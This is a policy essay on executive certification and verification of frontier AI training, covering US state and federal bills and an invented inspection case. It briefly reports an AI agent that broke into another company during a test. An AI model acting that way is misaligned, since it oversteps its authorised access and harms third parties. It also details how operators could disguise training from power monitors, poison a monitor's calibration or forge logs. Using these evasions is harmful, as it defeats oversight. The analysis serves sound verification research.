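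Legislators kept changing the standard. Earlier drafts exempted a model from most duties if its developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. In June they changed this to "reasonable assurance" and added that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. By the end of August they had dropped the exemption and required developers to take "reasonable care". An officer can say much more about the care his own company took than about what strangers might do with its model, but by then the bill no longer required an oath.

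The June draft did let developers safely correct one kind of mistake. A developer that had wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. California's perjury law also gives the signatory some protection, because a court cannot convict when the only proof of falsity is one witness's testimony. If an engineer testified that his company had faked its tests, a conviction would have required logs or a second witness to support him.

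Investors and start-up founders campaigned against the perjury clause, warning that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right about the law, although the bill's duties were vague enough to give officers some reason to worry. In August he accepted amendments that removed the clause, but maintained that opponents had misrepresented it and that civil penalties would be enough to deter lying.

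The version that the California Legislature passed later that month had no Frontier Model Division and instead required a "statement of compliance" to the state's Attorney General. The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign it. The statement also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, what materials he had reviewed and which outside parties he had relied on. That description would have helped an investigator even without the oath. At Davis-Besse, David Geisen could dispute what he had read before he signed the green sheet, because the sheet did not require him to state what he had read.

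Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention the officer's signed statement. Neither version of the bill gave foreign or international inspectors access to that statement, though under the June draft they could have read the state's published summary of the certifications.

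### SB 53 punishes the company

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires developers to publish a report with each new model, and large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish a safety framework as well. No officer has to sign either document. Instead, the law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

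Suppose a company announces that, before release, it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, but its staff had tested only an earlier version. Under the oath in SB 1047, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew this when signing. Under SB 53, the Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone knew. The company avoids liability only if its belief was honest and reasonable, so it can be held liable for carelessness. But the company, rather than the officer, pays the penalty, and $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

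Foreign inspectors can use the published documents as a baseline. They would find little to measure, because the law does not require companies to publish how many chips they have or what ran on them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance around the world.

### New York and Illinois

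New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's Attorney General sue a large developer for making false statements or failing to submit required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither the RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 is known to require a personal certification from an executive.

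New York could model an AI certification on the cybersecurity certification it requires from banks and insurers. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the RAISE Act's new oversight office, already collects that certification every year. Each company's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer must both sign it. They either certify that the company materially complied with the department's rules in the previous year or acknowledge that it did not, list the rules it broke and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

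An honest executive who knows of a problem can still sign the second form truthfully. The second signature also commits the person most likely to know about the problem to the statement, as Sarbanes-Oxley did with HealthSouth's finance chiefs. But "materially complied" is a legal conclusion and has the same weakness as "we comply".

### Who signs under the FRONTIER bill

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would put oversight under a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report to Commerce at least every six months.

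The outsiders sign certifications. The lead auditor certifies the results of the audit, and the verifier's lead partner certifies that the verifier's report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". The bill does not qualify this with "to the best of my knowledge", so the partner would be vouching for records that the developer supplied. The partner must also describe in the report any limits on their access, which can give them some protection.

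The developer's executives do not sign anything. After each assessment, the developer must send Commerce its own report with the name and contact details of the verifier's lead partner, but it need not name anyone on its own staff who vouches for the contents. Its registration lists three points of contact, the first of whom is responsible only for receiving inquiries.

The penalties for false statements fall on organisations:

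| False statement | Who answers for it | Maximum penalty in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly inaccurate or misleading report on a new model | Developer | $1 million a day |
| False information in the company's registration | Large developer | $10,000 a day |
| Material misrepresentation or omission in the report after an assessment | Very large developer | $1 million a day |
| Knowing misrepresentation or omission in the verifier's report | Verifier | Loss of licence |

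A false report on a new model that stayed uncorrected for 30 days could thus cost $30 million, and a false registration $300,000. The rule on new models also bans "a false impression", which would cover a literally true but misleading answer like the film producer's in *Bronston*. The rule has the same good-faith exception as SB 53, but the exception matters less here because the federal bill requires that the developer knew the statement was inaccurate, and a developer could hardly make such a statement in good faith.

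The bill allows prison sentences, of up to ten years, only for people who wilfully violate an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, or who direct others to do so. An executive who lied to Commerce could still be prosecuted under section 1001, as he could for a false chemical report. If he gave false records to a verifier who unknowingly signed a false report, prosecutors could charge him with causing the false statement, much as they charged Denys Korotkiy over the Donald's oil record book. In either case, they would first have to work out which employee was responsible, a step that a signature would have made unnecessary.

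The bill does include a procedure for discrepancies. If a verifier learns that something the developer told Commerce after an assessment is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading, it has seven days to report this to Commerce and the developer. The developer then has seven days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The verifier may also refer violations to the US Attorney General. These steps resemble those an international inspectorate would take, except that the developer chooses and hires the verifier.

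Verifiers and very large developers would have to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. A company could therefore lawfully discard this material at about the time the deadline for a false-statement charge passed. There is no general duty to keep chip logs or internal messages that no assessor has used. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time of the events. Volkswagen's deletion of files supports this argument. A verifier who arrives six months after a training run can examine only what the company chose to keep.

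The bill would give foreign inspectors no access to the reports. Commerce would have to restrict incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need to know, and the assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The department could become the American national authority under an AI agreement, as the State Department is for chemical weapons, but Congress would probably have to authorise it to pass the reports on. The bill also requires the wrong information for inspections. A report on a new model would list its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not the chips used to train it.

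### Still in committee

According to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. It had gone no further when Democrats won both chambers in November. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will have to start again.

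Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the changes they describe would require an executive's signature.

The July text would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which would probably rule out a certification like the one in SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the proposal Trahan summarized on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive. That change could help a state that wanted such a signature, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities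 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president.

Two other proposals also target companies. Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, mentions no executive signature. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day.

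Under the Kill Switch bill, whether an executive has an incident to report depends on the bill's definitions. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties. The agent was being tested and used an unreleased model, so an OpenAI executive could arguably have certified, truthfully, that the company had no incident to report.

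### The White House accord and broken promises

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, joined President Trump at the White House in signing an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and carries no penalty.

The accord would be of little use to an inspector even if it were binding. The executives promised what their companies would do, and a promise is not false just because someone later breaks it. To prove it false, a prosecutor would have to show that the signatory never meant to keep it. The accord also contains no figures for chips or computing that later evidence could contradict.

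The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act against an AI developer that breaks a public promise. Federal law bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It has brought many cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. By the same reasoning, a developer may have deceived its customers if it tells the public that an outside auditor checks its safety controls and no auditor does. A bank choosing an AI supplier, for example, could well care about the audit.

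The company would reply that a ceremony at the White House is not advertising, and that "internal controls" is too vague to mislead anyone. Its case would be weaker if it had repeated the promise in its sales material. Even if the FTC won, a first violation would usually lead to an order to stop, with fines only if the company broke the order. The President also appoints the commissioners, and he may not want them to embarrass companies that signed his accord.

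But an FTC order can require the kind of signature that AI laws lack. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. The FTC later accused it of violating that settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. Under that order, Mark Zuckerberg has to certify every quarter that the company is complying with its privacy programme, and a false certification exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties. So the head of a major AI developer already has a personal certification duty, though it concerns users' data and the FTC needed two cases over seven years to impose it.

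### Checks that cross a border

The European Commission, which acts for 27 states, is the closest thing to an international AI inspectorate. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from any developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the company was only negligent. The company's lawyers may supply the answer, and no executive has to certify it.

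Export papers come closer to a signed declaration of AI hardware. The United States requires licences to sell advanced chips to China and some other countries, and foreign buyers of controlled goods often have to sign a statement of who will use them and for what. Wilfully lying to the Commerce Department in these documents can bring up to 20 years in prison. American officials visit some buyers to check that the goods are at the declared location, though in China they need the government's agreement.

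A signed statement that 5,000 chips will stay in a named building is far easier to check than a claim of "reasonable care". But it covers only chips that need a licence, and it does not record what they compute. Enforcement also depends on one government's priorities. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. According to *The New York Times*, Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

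The United States and China have not agreed on anything similar for AI development itself. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. Neither government is known to have offered declarations of chips or training runs, or to have accepted inspections of them. An incident channel requires neither, because one government can warn the other that an AI system has escaped its developer's control without disclosing how many chips the developer has. The government that receives such a warning gets no declared figures to check.

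## A worked AI case: a certified training run and a conflicting power record

No agreement yet gives inspectors such figures, so the following case is invented. A group of governments has agreed that each will give notice of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold also used in SB 1047 and a since-revoked American executive order. Each AI developer files a certification with its national authority, which passes it to an international inspectorate. On 15 June, the chief executive of one developer certifies that the company's largest run so far this year used 40,000 chips for 60 days, from 1 March to 29 April. That puts the run below the threshold, so his government has given no notice. But the inspectorate's power meter at the data centre recorded the same load for 90 days, until 29 May.

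### Sixty days or ninety

An inspector can estimate the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the utilisation and the time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of top speed that the work actually achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. These chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the executive has certified a utilisation of 40%:

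40,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 × (60 × 86,400) = 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Over 90 days the same calculation gives 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would have required notice. The company may not know its utilisation exactly, so the inspectors repeat the calculation for 35% and 45%:

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.09 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 40% | 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
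| 45% | 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.40 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The highest figure for 60 days is below the limit and the lowest figure for 90 days is above it, so this much uncertainty about utilisation cannot explain the gap. At 40% utilisation, the run would have passed the limit on its 73rd day, 12 May.

A larger error in the utilisation estimate could explain the conflict, because at a utilisation below 32%, even 90 days of work would have stayed within the limit. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, so the inspectors need evidence for the range they use.

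The power meter cannot provide that evidence alone, because a chip can use the same energy on a few energy-intensive operations or on many that each use less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* An operator who arranged the work cleverly could hide extra operations equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity without using more energy than honest work might. Their worst-case estimate was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a number format in which the chip runs faster. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

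At full speed, the invented cluster could perform 2.07 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days. If the A100 percentages applied to it, the company could hide 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from inspectors who had only a meter, enough to put even a 60-day run well over the limit. With the extra checks, it could hide only 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the run's total would be 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below the limit.

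The answer also depends on what counts as an operation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. Suppose the chips work at 40% of top speed if these repeats aren't counted and at 50% if they are. With the repeats counted, the 60-day run comes to 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it needed notice.

### What the executive files

The page that the executive signs is short, but he files supporting material with it:

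- an inventory of the 40,000 chips, with serial numbers and locations;
- logs from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, with the start and end of each job;
- the dates of the run, and whether it ended with the last change to the model or when the chips moved on to other work;
- definitions of a run and an operation, including the number format and the treatment of repeated operations and failed jobs;
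- a hash of each supporting file that stays at the company;
- the name of the person who supplied each figure, with any doubts that person had.

The company also has to keep enough material for someone to repeat part of the training. Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that developers store a transcript of each run, containing the training data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. These are the company's most valuable secrets, so it would keep them on its own premises and give the inspectorate only their hashes.

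A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Changing "April" to "May" in a log produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Nobody can recover a file from its hash unless the file is so short that they can guess its contents and test each guess. A company can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to a short file before hashing it.

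If the company hands over its job log in July and the hash matches the one filed on 15 June, the inspectors know that nobody has altered the log since 15 June, but not whether it was accurate then. Suppose the run continued after 29 April under a new job number, and the company filed only the log for the old one. Every line in that log would be true and its hash would match, but the log would leave out 30 days of work.

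Hashes are more useful if the company files them daily. Someone who decides in June to hide what happened in May would then have to alter logs whose hashes the inspectorate already holds. To avoid that, the company would have to start falsifying its records on 30 April and keep them consistent every day afterwards.

The hash can also help an honest executive. If his staff gave him an incomplete log, the filed hash proves which version he had when he signed, so nobody can later substitute a fuller one to make it look as if he lied.

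### What the instruments can show

An hourly power reading shows how much electricity the data centre used, but not what it was used for. A faster meter may also show signs of training, in which thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then pause to exchange results. Each cycle takes about a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. But after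 a full day the method caught 87% of the disguised runs, and in a small experiment the disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

All the power traces in that study were simulated, and nobody had checked the simulation's model of inference (running a finished model to answer requests) against real measurements. Some innocent work also has a regular rhythm like training, including large batches of inference run with no customers waiting. The method therefore detects a regular schedule, and inspectors still have to find out what kind of work was running.

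A sensor on a single chip can pick up much more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second and told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the current during work that an operator had declared and looked for departures from that pattern. Its monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

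He also used only one chip and a small model. If 40,000 chips each had a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, the inspectorate would receive about 4,500 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but inspectors would clearly need to combine the signals before acting on them.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes taps that would hash a data centre's traffic as it passes. The company would keep the traffic itself, and the inspectorate could later pick a hash and have the matching data examined in a sealed computer room. If the company could not produce matching data, it would fail the check.

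Taps are better suited to inference than to training, because inference requests have to enter a group of chips and the answers have to leave it. A training run exchanges most of its data inside the cluster, over links so fast that engineers do not yet know whether simple taps will work on them at a reasonable cost. In the invented case, taps on the outside connections could show whether the company was serving customers in May, but a lack of customer traffic would not prove that it was training.

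The chips record their own power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such readings, taken once a second, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy. When training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. They tested up to eight chips at a time, and their method depends on hardware that stops the operator from altering the readings. Without that protection, the logs are no better as evidence than the company's own declarations.

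Shavit's proposal includes a chip log that would be much more useful here. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model the chip was working on. Inspectors could then check whether the chips were still training the March model in May. But many chips already in use lack the security features this requires, so the inspectors in this case have only a fast power meter, taps on the outside connections and whatever records the company provides.

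### From the meter to the staff

Cankaya points out that a failed technical check could result from cheating, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. He wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for telling these apart, but does not specify the steps. A sensible procedure would start by testing the inspectorate's own equipment, since an accusation based on a broken meter would be hard to take back.

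The inspectors check the meter's clock, seals and calibration, and make sure it measures only the hall with the 40,000 chips. They look for a reading that repeats exactly from 30 April, which would suggest the meter had frozen. The electricity supplier's bills and the cooling system's records provide a rough comparison. The inspectors also ask the company to run an ordinary training job for an hour, to see whether the meter picks it up. Kimpson found that such a test could expose a badly set up monitor that otherwise seemed fine because it raised no false alarms. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of known training, while a working one flagged all of it.

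On 1 July the inspectorate asks the company what ran on the chips from 30 April to 29 May. It requests a signed answer from a named person within ten days and tells the company to preserve its records. It does not mention the training pattern in the power meter's readings, so that the company cannot do as Iraq did and shape its answer to fit the evidence.

The company has to account for 28.8 million chip-hours (40,000 chips for 720 hours). Under the kind of accounting Scher and Thiergart propose, these would be too few for a violation on their own, because a new run at 40% utilisation would need about 69 million to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Added to the chip-hours from the 60 declared days, they are more than enough for a violation, so the inspectors have to find out whether the work in May continued the same run.

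The company could say that the chips were doing inference. If so, the network taps should show requests and answers, probably fewer at night. If the company was processing a large batch of documents, there might be no daily pattern, and the power readings could look like training. The inspectors can ask for a random sample of the inputs, run it through the declared model, and compare the results with the original answers. However, Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept. An honest company might therefore be unable to provide a sample.

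The company could instead say that it trained a different model. Thirty days at the same rate is 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would not require notice. The earliest checkpoint from May should show whether this is true, because a new model normally starts from random values, whereas a continued run starts from the last checkpoint. Under a definition of a run like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the company could not avoid the limit by renaming the last 30 days of training.

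A third possibility is that jobs failed. After a serious fault, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the lost work. If the agreement does not count discarded work, a run that lasted 90 days might contain only 60 days of countable operations. The job logs should show the faults and the repeated steps. Power use should also fall while the chips wait for repairs, so a month of repeated failures is hard to reconcile with a steady load.

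The inspectors also rerun part of the declared training, in a computer room that both sides trust. They choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the company saved a checkpoint every hour, the 60 days contain 1,440 intervals, each representing 40,000 chip-hours. Repeating ten of them on 1,000 chips of the same kind would take about 17 days, assuming the job can run efficiently on so few. If 5% of the intervals were false, ten random checks would have a 60% chance of missing them all. Checkpoints saved every few minutes would let the inspectors check more intervals with the same amount of computing.

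A company could also splice records from different runs. Nearly every interval would then pass, and ten random checks would have less than a 1% chance of including a false join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running a test that needs little compute on every interval, alongside the compute-heavy test on a few.

Rerunning the March and April work shows whether it was real and provides evidence about utilisation, but it cannot show what happened in May. To investigate May, the inspectors can compare the last declared checkpoint with the model the company now sells. If their hashes differ, the company has to explain how it got from one to the other. More training would change the hash, but so would compression, which companies also use before selling models.

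Finally, the inspectors interview the people named in the file, along with the engineers who ran the scheduler and the technicians who maintained the hall, asking each person separately what was running on 10 May. To protect anyone who wants to say more, Baker and colleagues suggest that all the relevant employees spend the same length of time in a building controlled by the inspectorate. A small, loyal group could still agree on a false story.

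### Time to correct the certification

The inspectorate gives the company until 31 July to file a correction. The executive has to sign it, explain the mistake and attach any missing logs. If he admits to 90 days, his government also has to send the overdue notice.

Such a deadline is useful only if telling the truth is safer than staying silent. One model is 18 U.S.C. § 1623, an American law under which a witness who admits to false testimony during the same court proceeding can escape prosecution. Most courts allow this only if the lie has not yet affected the proceeding much and was not about to come out anyway. The general false-statement law, section 1001, has no such provision, so an executive who corrected a knowingly false report to an agency could still face charges.

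An AI agreement could protect anyone who corrects a certification before the inspectorate asks about it, whatever the reason for the error. Once it has asked, only honest mistakes should get full protection. Otherwise an executive could lie, wait to see whether inspectors noticed, and then correct the record without penalty. An executive who lied would still need a reason to admit it, so a prompt and full correction could reduce the penalty.

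### The executive's reply of 20 April

On 20 July, an engineer at the company gives the inspectorate a copy of an internal exchange from 20 April. In it, the head of research asks the chief executive to extend the main training run by 30 days, and the chief executive approves. He signed the certification eight weeks later.

The message is evidence of what the executive knew, but it doesn't prove that the extension took place, since the company could have cancelled it the next day. To prove that, the inspectors need the power record and evidence that the same model was still training in May. The message also leaves room for innocent explanations. The executive might have forgotten about it, or a lawyer might have told him that the extension counted as a separate run. If the request also gave the expected total of 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, he would find it much harder to claim that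 he hadn't realised the run would pass the limit.

The inspectors cannot simply show him the message, because if only six people received it, the company could soon work out who had passed it on. The company might also have sent each of them a slightly different wording to catch a leak, in which case quoting one sentence would identify her.

The inspectors can use the message to decide what to ask for. A request for all approvals of computing time between March and June would cover it without singling it out. If the company hands over its own copy, the inspectors can rely on that and never mention hers. If the company hands over everything except that message, they have good reason to suspect concealment, but they cannot confront the company without revealing that they already had a copy.

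A criminal trial would restrict them further. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may have to name an informant whose identity would help the defence, or drop the case. The engineer should hear about this risk before she decides whether to let a prosecutor use her evidence. If she refuses and the company never produces its own copy, the inspectorate may be left with a message it believes but cannot use against anyone. The inspectorate also has to consider who will read the referral, because officials who helped hide the run would have reasons to find her.

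### Forged logs and planted messages

The message could also be fake. A rival company, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge might want to ruin the executive, and anyone can produce a convincing screenshot. A hash can't reveal a forgery made before the message was hashed.

In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents supposedly showing that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter from 2000 carried the signature of a man who had not been Niger's foreign minister since 1989. Investigators could find the forger's mistakes by checking the documents against public facts.

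The inspectors should likewise compare the message with evidence that a forger would have struggled to arrange. They can look for copies in old backups and on other recipients' devices, and for replies that make sense only if the message was real. If the scheduler received an instruction to extend the job an hour after the message was sent, and the company then told a customer that the new model would be a month late, the message is probably genuine. Someone who controlled the company's computers could alter the copies, the replies and the scheduler's records, but would find it harder to change an email that the customer had already received.

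A forged log is more likely to hide a violation. If the company has a copy of the power readings, it can write a job log to fit them, with a large inference job starting on 30 April and ending on 29 May. The match between the log and the meter would then prove nothing. Inspectors would do better to compare the log with data that the forger has not seen or could not change, such as hashes of network traffic.

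The forger may also be someone below the executive. A head of research who had extended the run without permission could give the executive a false log to sign, and might plant the message of 20 April to shift the blame. The executive would then have certified a false figure in good faith. This is one reason to find out who had access to the message system before referring anyone.

A company could interfere with the monitoring itself. Kimpson's monitor learned what to ignore from recordings of permitted work, including about 28 minutes used to set its alarm level. When he added 90 seconds of training to those 28 minutes, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training but raised no false alarms. It still detected undisguised training, so the inspectors' one-hour test of their meter would not have revealed the problem.

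### Correction, report or referral

Suppose first that the mistake was honest. The head of research had the authority to extend the run and did so under a new job number. The analyst who prepared the certification searched only for the old number, and the executive, who in this version never saw a request for an extension, signed what he received. On 25 July he files a correction with the second job log, which matches the network hashes and the power record, and the government sends its late notice. The state has broken the rule on notice, but there is no case against the executive.

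The second job log resolves the discrepancy but does not show that the mistake was honest. An executive who had lied could file the same correction and blame the same analyst. Unless someone produces evidence of what he knew, the inspectorate will treat him as it would an honest executive. Some liars will escape this way, but the inspectors will at least have the true length of the run, which the agreement needs most.

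In another version, the company says the chips were processing a batch of customers' documents in May. It says it deleted the documents at the customers' request, and it cannot produce a job log. The meter recorded a pattern that resembles training, but batch inference could also produce it. Either no insider comes forward, or the engineer does but will not let anyone use her message. The inspectorate then reports to the member governments that the state has not accounted for 28.8 million chip-hours. It should not claim that the run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because it has not proved that the work in May belonged to the same run. The governments may still find that the state broke its duty to keep records, but the inspectorate has no grounds to refer the executive.

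The case for a referral is strong only if the evidence is consistent. The company's server holds the message of 20 April. The earliest checkpoint from May continues from the last one in April, and the power record confirms that the work lasted until 29 May. On 10 July the executive signed an answer to the inspectorate repeating that the run had ended after 60 days, and he let the correction deadline pass. He might have forgotten in June what he approved in April, but in July he was answering a direct question about those 30 days.

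Only the message clearly distinguishes his case from an honest mistake. His second false answer makes forgetfulness less likely, but he could have relied on the same bad log twice. The inspectorate sends the national prosecutor both signed statements, the company's copy of the message, the checkpoints, the meter's data and calibration records, and a list of the innocent explanations it tested. It separately reports the missing notice to the member governments, because the state owed that notice whether or not the executive lied. It leaves the engineer's name out of both the referral and the report unless she has agreed to testify.
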